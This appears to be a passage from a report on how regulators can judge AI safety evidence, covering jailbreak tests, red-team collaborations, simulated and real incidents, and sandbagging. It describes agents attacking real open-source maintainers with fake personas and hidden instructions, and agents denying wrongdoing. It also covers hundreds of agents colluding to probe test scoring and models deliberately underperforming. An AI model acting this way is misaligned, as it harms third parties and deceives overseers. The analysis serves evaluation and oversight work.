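Officials then have to decide whether 21 hours is enough to put anyone off. Clymer and colleagues answer with a risk model in which safeguards work by making an attack take longer. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* answers a day. With an unprotected model this takes *r/Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E(r)* days, then:

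> time needed with safeguards = r/Q + E(r)

The other main input is how long people will keep trying. In an invented example, an attack needs 200 answers and the attacker can use 10 a day, so it takes 20 days with an unprotected model. Safeguards add 40 days. Without any AI, the attack would take 200 days. Each year 100 people start, and for simplicity, everyone who keeps trying long enough succeeds.

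| Situation | Days needed | People who persevere that long | Successes added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 1 | – |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 40 | 39 |
| Model with safeguards | 60 | 5 | 4 |

In this example, anyone patient enough can bypass the safeguards, but the safeguards still prevent about 90% of the harm the unprotected model would have added.

The third column is the weak point, because no red team can find out how patient terrorists are. If 15 people were willing to spend 60 days, the protected model would add 14 successes instead of 4. The number of attackers in SaferAI's and GovAI's risk models was similarly hard to estimate. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a company can compensate by choosing its inputs cautiously.

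The method also suits some dangers better than others. Making a pathogen takes many questions over weeks or months, which gives safeguards many chances to slow the attacker down, but a hacker might need only a few good answers, and the requests may look like ordinary security work. The AI Security Institute, in its summary of the paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, calls the method one possible way of connecting test results to decisions. Companies could also argue that society can defend itself well enough, for example because the computer systems an attacker would target have been strengthened.

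### How long the attacks took

The best-known result comes from comparing two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert at the UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, with the systems complying with 98% and 89% of harmful requests.

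The institute also compared systems from different companies, requests of different kinds, and models with open and closed weights:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, same type of misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Other misuse and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
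| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 40-fold increase is real progress, but it compares only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. For the older system, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, which took 10 minutes. The newer one took seven hours because the expert had to invent an attack. Only the seven hours therefore includes the work of discovering the weakness. If the expert had published the new attack, other people might have been able to repeat it in minutes until the company fixed the weakness.

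The compliance rates show how often a system answered, but the institute warns that they don't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a beginner could have used them.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects, partly because companies have added monitoring specifically for it. Dangerous biological requests also have relatively few innocent uses, so companies can block more of them without annoying customers. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find, and that systems answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. A regulator who saw only the biology result would greatly overestimate the same system's defences against other threats, such as criminal misuse.

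More capable models don't seem to be much harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they had withstood attacks in a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness seems to depend instead on how much work a company puts into its defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the program that monitors it has not kept up.

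These times may also apply only when people do the work by hand. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, testers should report how much computing it uses alongside the hours an expert spends, as they do for hacking tests.

The result from the private firms that found no severe jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra is more recent but less detailed. Comparing it with the institute's seven hours would require knowing how long each firm tried, what access it had, and how severe a jailbreak had to be to count.

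### Fixing the weaknesses and testing again

When testers find a jailbreak, they normally report it privately so that the company can fix it before anyone else uses it, and then they attack again. British and American testers did this in long collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests of its biological safeguards that began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI models with some protections removed, prototypes of the safeguards, and its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off individual defences so that the institute could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

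UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports to OpenAI. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to measure and improve the system. Others described gaps in the product's setup that let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI responded by changing the software, fixing how it enforced its policies, and training its filters further.

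ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI, the American centre, examined whether an outsider could turn the agent against its user. It found two flaws that it first thought were harmless because of OpenAI's other protections. Its team then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

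Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers examined them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. The models they tested ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and refine it against harder ones. They could also see the filters' scores and use them to tell whether an attempt was getting closer to evading detection.

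Most of the weaknesses Anthropic describes let disguised requests past the filters. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak revealed a more general problem, so Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. This is probably the best argument for testing over several months, because a two-week test before a launch might have found the jailbreak but would have left little time for a redesign and none to check whether it worked.

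Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards improved, because neither company reports how long an attack took before and after the changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms CAISI's part in the work, but both refer readers to the companies for the details. OpenAI reports that, in the expert judgement of the UK government's institute, its safeguards were "substantially strengthened".

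Testers face a trade-off between finding flaws quickly and measuring how hard they are to find. UK AISI had inside information about OpenAI's safeguards and couldn't be banned, so it found some failures that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. This is a good way to improve a product, but a flaw that took the institute seven hours to find with that help might take an outsider weeks. A government that wants both results would do well to have one team with full access look for weaknesses and another with only a customer's access measure how long its attacks take.

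Retests have a similar problem. If a company trains its filters on a team's attacks and the same team then tries variations of them, the filters may look better than they are. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company trains on the red team's attacks only through the routine updates it would also make after release. Bringing in new testers for the final round would also help. NIST recommends considering a new round of red-teaming whenever a company adds safeguards in response to a risk, and modifying or delaying the release if the remaining risk is too high.

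The British institute has continued to make such arrangements. A partnership with Microsoft that AISI announced in May 2026 includes safeguard testing.

### What a failed attack proves

A red team that breaks a system in seven hours shows that people with its skills and access can do so. Others may be faster, so seven hours is an upper limit on the effort required. The number of weaknesses the team finds is a lower limit on the number that exist. Teams can also use these times to compare two versions of a product if both tests used the same budget and access and equally skilled people.

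Proving that a system is secure is much harder. If 20 testers each spend a week on a model and all fail, the true success rate for similar people could still be up to 17%, by the standard calculation. If the true rate were 1%, all 20 testers would fail about 82% of the time, and the company would then probably release the model believing that nobody could break it. If 1,000 equally skilled people then attacked it for a week each, at least one would almost certainly succeed and could tell everyone else.

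For this reason, both the British and the American documents say testing should continue after release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks for months, including on the internet, and has money to buy them. The company promises to bring the risk back down within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

Although every system can be broken, safeguards can still reduce harm by delaying attackers and helping companies detect them. A seven-hour attack is much less useful if the company notices it in the first hour. Towards the end of OpenAI's collaboration with UK AISI, developing a universal attack set off many warnings. Someone who tried this with an ordinary account would probably have attracted OpenAI's attention and eventually lost the account.

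Detection works best against the person who develops a jailbreak, because their attempts set off warnings. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak can skip most of those attempts, so the company has to notice the harmful conversations or discover that the jailbreak is on sale.

Whether a month is fast enough depends on the danger. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all of a model's safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, because attackers needed time to use the model's help. A month's delay would be acceptable in that case, but far too long if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such dangers as an open problem.

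Safeguards can also give the rest of society time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that AI has a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it easily. During that time, software companies can fix flaws and governments can tighten their rules. The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, and somebody will eventually release one without good safeguards. In hacking, the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so even perfect safeguards on closed models might not delay attackers for long.

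### Models that anyone can download

The usual test makes little sense for an open-weight model. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A user who runs the model on their own computer can also leave out the filters. The developer has no accounts to ban and can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed 20 minutes to jailbreak an open-weight model, but even that may overstate the strength of its defences, since a user who has removed the refusals doesn't need a jailbreak.

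NIST recommends considering every kind of access an attacker might have, including access to the code and weights. For an open-weight model, this means letting the red team retrain it rather than testing only its refusals, which a determined attacker will remove. Testers could then measure how much computing power, data and skill it takes to restore a dangerous ability, and how capable the altered model is afterwards.

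Similar problems can affect closed models. Some companies let customers adjust a model with extra training, or use it without some filters. The UK AI Security Institute warns that both can create weaknesses that are hard to fix, so testing the standard chatbot may reveal little about the version a business customer gets.

Since refusals are so easy to remove, some developers try to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge itself. One method is *unlearning*, in which developers try to erase particular knowledge after training. It is much cheaper than training a new model, but Clymer and colleagues cite research showing that current methods are fragile and that people can get around them.

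Developers can also filter harmful material out of the training data. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute mentioned early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful abilities while it still learns useful ones. In principle, filtering should last longer than a trained refusal, because an attacker would have to teach the model something new instead of just getting past a refusal. But the institute said it was unclear how precise and effective the method could be in practice. Much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon also has beneficial uses, so a filter that removes all of it might leave a model that is useless to a vaccine researcher.

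A low score on a biology test isn't enough to show that filtering the training data has worked. Attackers could retrain the model on the missing material or give it the relevant documents to read, so testers should try both. They should also compare the filtered model with a similar one trained on the unfiltered data. If a few days of cheap training closed the gap, filtering would have delayed attackers only briefly.

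The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 compared it with closed American models only on hacking ability. To measure how much harder the closed models are to misuse as sold, testers would have to attack each one as an ordinary customer, and attack K3 as someone who had downloaded it and could change it at will.

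## Simulations of unauthorised behaviour, and real incidents

Red teams that attack safeguards imitate people who want to do harm. But an agent can also do harm while carrying out a harmless request, for example by breaking into a stranger's computer because that is the quickest way to finish. To find out how readily a model would do that, testers give it legitimate work and an opportunity to exceed its instructions, and record what it does. Since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to study real incidents, some of which happened during the British government's own tests.

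### Building a simulated workplace

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes UK AISI's most detailed published simulation. The agent has to solve a hacking puzzle on a small network, and its instructions list the parts of the network it may attack. It also appears to have internet access, which looks like an oversight. In most scenarios the agent starts partway through the task, with a summary of everything it has supposedly tried, all of which failed. Agents on long tasks do work from such summaries, so the summary can put a model in the position of having worked for hours without success, and the testers don't have to run it for that long.

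The network and the internet are imaginary. When the agent types a command, a second language model makes up a plausible reply. The agent can therefore deceive the maintainer of an open-source project (the person who approves changes to freely shared software) without involving a real person. The second model makes mistakes, which can reveal to the agent that it is in a simulation. The testers gave the second model tools for details it tended to get wrong, and let it redo a reply when the agent noticed an error.

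The institute had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one several times, because the model being tested may behave well in one run and badly in the next. Other language models graded how far each run went through five stages: researching an outsider, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, trying to influence a human reviewer, and delivering malicious code. The researchers checked these grades. The first two stages affect nobody outside the test.

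Testers change one condition and rerun the scenario to find out why a model misbehaves. UK AISI has used this approach to study whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. It published alignment tests of three Claude models in November 2025 and an update on the sabotage tests in April 2026. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) varies four things: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model works alone or with a user, and whether the research is on the model itself. The last condition might give the model a reason to interfere, because the research could lead to the model being changed or replaced.

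The testers compare safety research with ordinary research that involves the same activities, and then remove the threat of replacement. Poor work only on safety research would be much more worrying than poor work on everything, which would probably just mean the model was bad at the job. The simulating model can spoil the comparison. It sometimes turned a task about improving mathematical ability into one about training a model to do pupils' homework for them, which models sometimes refused to help with. A tester who saw only the refusals could have mistaken them for objections to the research.

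### How often Astra attacked

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI ran the hacking simulation without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

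In a typical attack, Astra decided that part of the target's software came from a real open-source project with a similar name. It researched the maintainer, wrote malicious code, and submitted it from a fake account with a misleading explanation. Sometimes it offered harmless improvements first to gain trust. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to set up an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

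In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early tests, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the test software sent its standard reply, which told the agent to carry on and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. This result partly reflects the test software, but companies also leave agents to run unattended, and a generic "continue" message could have the same effect there.

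When the testers added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, complete attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for eight models on the same kind of simulation. Its figures for Astra and Sol are slightly higher than the September figures.

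| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
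| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the last column shows that this was mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because the attack was off limits. However, the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

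### How far a simulated rate carries over to real use

The 29% rate at which Astra attacked strangers comes from tests in which UK AISI chose difficult puzzles, told the model that everything so far had failed, and switched off the filters. Most users never put Astra in that situation, so the rate does not describe its work in general.

The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, in which Astra did better than Sol, gives a very different figure. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. The flagged cases included Astra reading Slack messages with a credential it had found and changing a script to get around a safeguard. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions, which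 may well be true of the tasks it simulated.

To estimate the number of real attacks from either rate, a regulator would need to know how often agents end up in such situations. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents do 10 million tasks a month and one in 100,000 resembles UK AISI's scenarios. At a rate of 29%, that would mean 29 attempted attacks a month before any filtering. If only one in a million did, there would be about three. Nobody has published the real proportion, so the simulated rate is more useful for comparing models or instructions than for predicting harm.

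In the October study, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the other models. Astra also claimed to see errors that weren't there, once calling a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would on the actual internet, which could explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol. UK AISI still counts the attacks as failures because they broke the instructions, regardless of whether anyone could be hurt.

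Some models suspect they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Because an agent can mistake the real world for a test, as happened in the July incident, its behaviour in a simulation is still relevant even if it said it was in one.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

The incident took place from 25 to 28 July, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exercise of 122 runs on two cyber ranges. AISI reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

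Those proportions don't mean much on their own, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same puzzle, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

In that effort, Mythos 5 mistook an unconnected open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, and hid instructions for any AI coding assistant reading the submission. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced it with a new version, claiming to have fixed an accident. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world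 harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the puzzle seem impossible to solve within the rules. Impossible tasks seem to make such behaviour more likely, but they can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

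On 28 July, general network monitoring alerted the institute's security team to unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. No system was monitoring the agents themselves as they worked.

### Replaying the incident

The causes of a real incident are hard to establish because it happens only once, so Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this one. They took the summary Mythos 5 had been working from just before it submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the target.

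With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With 16, it still went on with the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as completed attacks. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore had a large effect on the model's behaviour, while the facts about its target had no visible effect. The extra sentence about scope also had a large effect on Astra. Testers can easily add such a prohibition, but one that fails in 3 of 25 runs is unreliable.

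Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Anthropic also ran replays, and Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of those run from one particular point in the record, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The two sets of replays began from different materials, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour and that the July attack was not a fluke.

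Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated than any other model in the comparison. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI assistant in the project, though many human programmers keep one. All the bad arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewards a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but say their evidence is indirect.

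There is some doubt about whether this was motivated reasoning. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments were always more likely to lead to the conclusion that they were simulated. It would help to repeat the experiment in a setting where the model gained nothing by believing the target was simulated. If the bad arguments disappeared, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

If the diagnosis is right, it is bad news for companies that rely on reading a model's reasoning. In an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. Anthropic was more confident about the GitHub attack, saying that its internal systems would have flagged it immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos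 5 kept targeting real people*. An outside test of those systems would be stronger evidence than either statement. METR now has access to UK AISI's records for an independent review.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known incident began in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. From 11 to 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

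Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk wrote the August report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

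Group behaviour like this is hard to anticipate from simulations that test one agent at a time. UK AISI's scenarios might show that a model will attack a third party, but they wouldn't show hundreds of copies sharing what they had learned. The British incident was similar on a much smaller scale, and both incidents give testers reason to study groups of agents.

It is also worrying that a company with full access to its agents' records took about a week to discover that they had attacked somebody, and that the victim went public first. OpenAI has since put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It says these monitors read the model's reasoning and prompt its security staff to review and interrupt high-risk activity. That should shorten the delay, provided the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing.

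### What regulators are told

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* says they must do so immediately. In November Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reported that the Commission therefore sent both companies on 6 November further questions about the break-ins. According to Bloomberg, it had already approached them about the break-ins in October.

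Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Companies can't report what they don't know, so a duty to report works only if they also have to monitor their agents.

Searching past tests for incidents can take a lot of work. After a first automated pass for signs of internet access, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million test records. Anthropic says this found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but they were also the easiest to design a search for. A company that searches this thoroughly may also report more incidents than one that barely looks, so the number of reports is a poor measure of whose models are safest.

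The law may not cover every case either, because the Act has exemptions for research and most of these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave the Hugging Face breach as an example of an escape that brings a model under the Act even so. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The British incident did no known harm because a stranger was careful. A rule that applied only after harm would have excluded it, though it was one of the most informative cases of the year.

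Help Net Security reported that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. Virkkunen said several US states are investigating.

### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

A simulation can be repeated hundreds of times with one detail changed, and it can include models that have not yet caused any trouble, but the model may recognise that it is in a simulation. Nobody can dismiss a real attack as an artefact of the simulation, but there are few to learn from, and most public information about them comes from the companies whose models were involved. The exceptions are valuable. Hugging Face announced its own breach, UK AISI published a long technical report within about a week of discovering its incident, and Transluce reported in September that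 it had found early traces of rogue agents on a public website.

Simulations and real incidents are most useful together. UK AISI based its Astra simulation on the July attacks and similar cases at the companies, and then found the same behaviour in models from two developers. Because its designers were looking for that particular failure, the simulation can't independently confirm how common such attacks are. The institute says it still needs ways to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

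Some worrying behaviour may appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for that use. The institute argues that governments and companies should rely less on testing before release and more on releasing models gradually, monitoring them live and handling incidents. The summer's events support this, although the monitoring in place at the time was slow.

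### Making the tests safe

Nearly all of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, testers remove the filters from a very capable model and tell it to attack something. If they then connect the model to the internet, on purpose or by accident, the test itself is dangerous.

Accidents have been common. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same outside firm, which Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* identifies as Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error gave it some. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a similar mistake at Irregular let OpenAI's models get online, where they hacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the exercise's invented company.

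Critics questioned UK AISI's deliberate choice to give agents open internet access. The programmer Simon Willison thought it entirely unsurprising that agents with such access and no filters attacked real targets. Obsolete, which otherwise praised the institute's openness, asked why it had run the test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute had other warnings too. In April, as AISI reported at the time, an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. The institute accepts that it based its assessment of the risk of internet access on older models and did not revisit that assessment quickly enough.

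The institute's remedies are mostly ordinary good practice. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute has been building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it works, and it checks that each puzzle has a legitimate solution. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the work still to do. It has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. OpenAI has promised outside testers a set of recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

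Tighter controls make a test less realistic. A real attacker can go online for tools and information, so a model that can't may look less capable than it is. Allowing access to an approved list of websites, or storing copies of the tools an agent is likely to need, would restore some of the realism. Losing the rest seems reasonable if it prevents attacks on strangers, particularly for a public body whose findings depend on companies being willing to lend it their models. The AI Office's contractors will face the same choice when they test models as agents.

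Setup errors still occur. UK AISI later tested models on Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated network, with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the exercise in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that went to completion. The mistake put no outsider at risk this time, but because of it the results don't show whether either model could have got into the network from outside.

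## What a regulator can and cannot verify

GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, which proved that it could do so from its starting position. The institute would have learned much less from 12 failures, because the model might have lacked the skill, or the testers might have given it the wrong tools, stopped too early or set a puzzle with no solution.

If a model completes a task in testing, and the testers have ruled out cheating and scoring errors, then it has the ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because different testers or more effort might have led it to succeed. A company arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous has to rely on such failures, so a regulator has to decide how much they prove.

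### From failed tests to inability

The company's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the model had the dangerous ability, the tests would probably have revealed it.
2. The tests did not reveal it.
3. So the model probably lacks the ability.
4. Nothing will give it the ability after release.
5. So this danger is no reason to hold the model back.

Step 1 holds only if the testers got close to the model's best performance, the model did not underperform on purpose, and the tasks resembled what an attacker would need to do. Step 4 is a prediction about what other people will do with the model later.

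Probability theory shows how much depends on step 1. Let *p* be the chance, before any testing, that the model has the ability, and let *d* be the chance that the tests would reveal the ability if it were there. If a model without the ability never passes, then after the tests have failed:

> chance that the model has the ability = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability. If the tests would reveal that ability nine times in ten and the model fails them, the chance falls to about 4%. If the tests would reveal it only half the time, the chance is still about 18%.

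Each premise behind step 1 limits *d*. Suppose a regulator is 80% confident in the elicitation, 95% confident that the model did not hold back, and 80% confident that the tasks were relevant. If these are independent and the tests work only when all three hold, *d* is about 61%, and a model that fails the tests still has a 14% chance of having the ability. These numbers are invented, but a regulator who accepts a company's claim of inability is implicitly choosing numbers like them. Running the same test again doesn't help much, because any fault in the tools will affect every run.

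### Did the testers get the best out of the model?

In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much of a model's capability as a well-motivated attacker might. It has since published a protocol for elicitation experiments, but nobody can observe a model's maximum capability, so testers have to look for indirect signs that they are near it.

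One sign that testers have found the limit of a model's abilities is that more effort stops improving the results. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's token limit, so a failure at that limit would have been weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task. Another sign is that the testers' results match the developer's. The institute asks companies for their internal results and for regular discussions with the staff who know the model best. If a company's engineers get 70% on a task and the government's testers get 40%, the testers have missed something. Matching results are less reassuring, because a company that hopes to release a model has little reason to search hard for dangerous abilities.

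Tests can also use the wrong tasks. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not strong evidence of low ability in the others. When testers substitute a harmless task for one that is too dangerous to test, they can conclude little from a failure unless experts have shown that the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task.

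Giving a model partial credit for the stages it completes makes a failed test more informative. A regulator can use the score to judge how close the model is to a threshold and when to test it again.

### Will the model stay as weak as it was?

A model can become more capable after release, even if nobody changes its weights. Its developer may connect it to web search or let it work with longer documents, and other people may publish better software for running it as an agent. The developer may also let customers train it further. The AI Security Institute suggested retesting models after changes like these, as well as at intervals during development.

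The developer of an open-weight model can't control what happens to it after release. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", the extra training that anyone with the weights can do. A tester who examined such a model without fine-tuning it could correctly find that it lacked an ability that a user might later restore.

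A finding that a model cannot do something should therefore have an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate it. This is practical for a closed model because the regulator can require a new test after each important update. For an open-weight model, the regulator has to estimate before publication how much capability other people could add.

### Sandbagging

A model that deliberately performed poorly would undermine step 1 even if the testers did everything else right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, measured how well skilled people can detect such models. One team trained five models, two of them to underperform on certain tests. The organisers could switch the hidden ability back on, so they knew the right answers. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

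In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. In the second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Taylor and colleagues had more success restoring the hidden ability than identifying which models were hiding it. Training an underperforming model on a single correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance on that task. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, in one case by 10 percentage points, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. They recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they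 can detect it.

That advice suits a regulator well, which mostly needs to know what the model can do at its best. To follow it, the regulator needs a correct example of each task and either the model's weights or an interface for training it. For original research, there may not be a correct example. Training on one task also didn't reliably restore performance on another, so a regulator can't train a model on harmless puzzles and assume that every hidden ability will appear.

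None of this shows that released models sandbag, because the researchers built these models to do it. The study involved ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of detectives, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not reliably sandbag undetected unless somebody had trained them to, but they offer no strong assurance of this.

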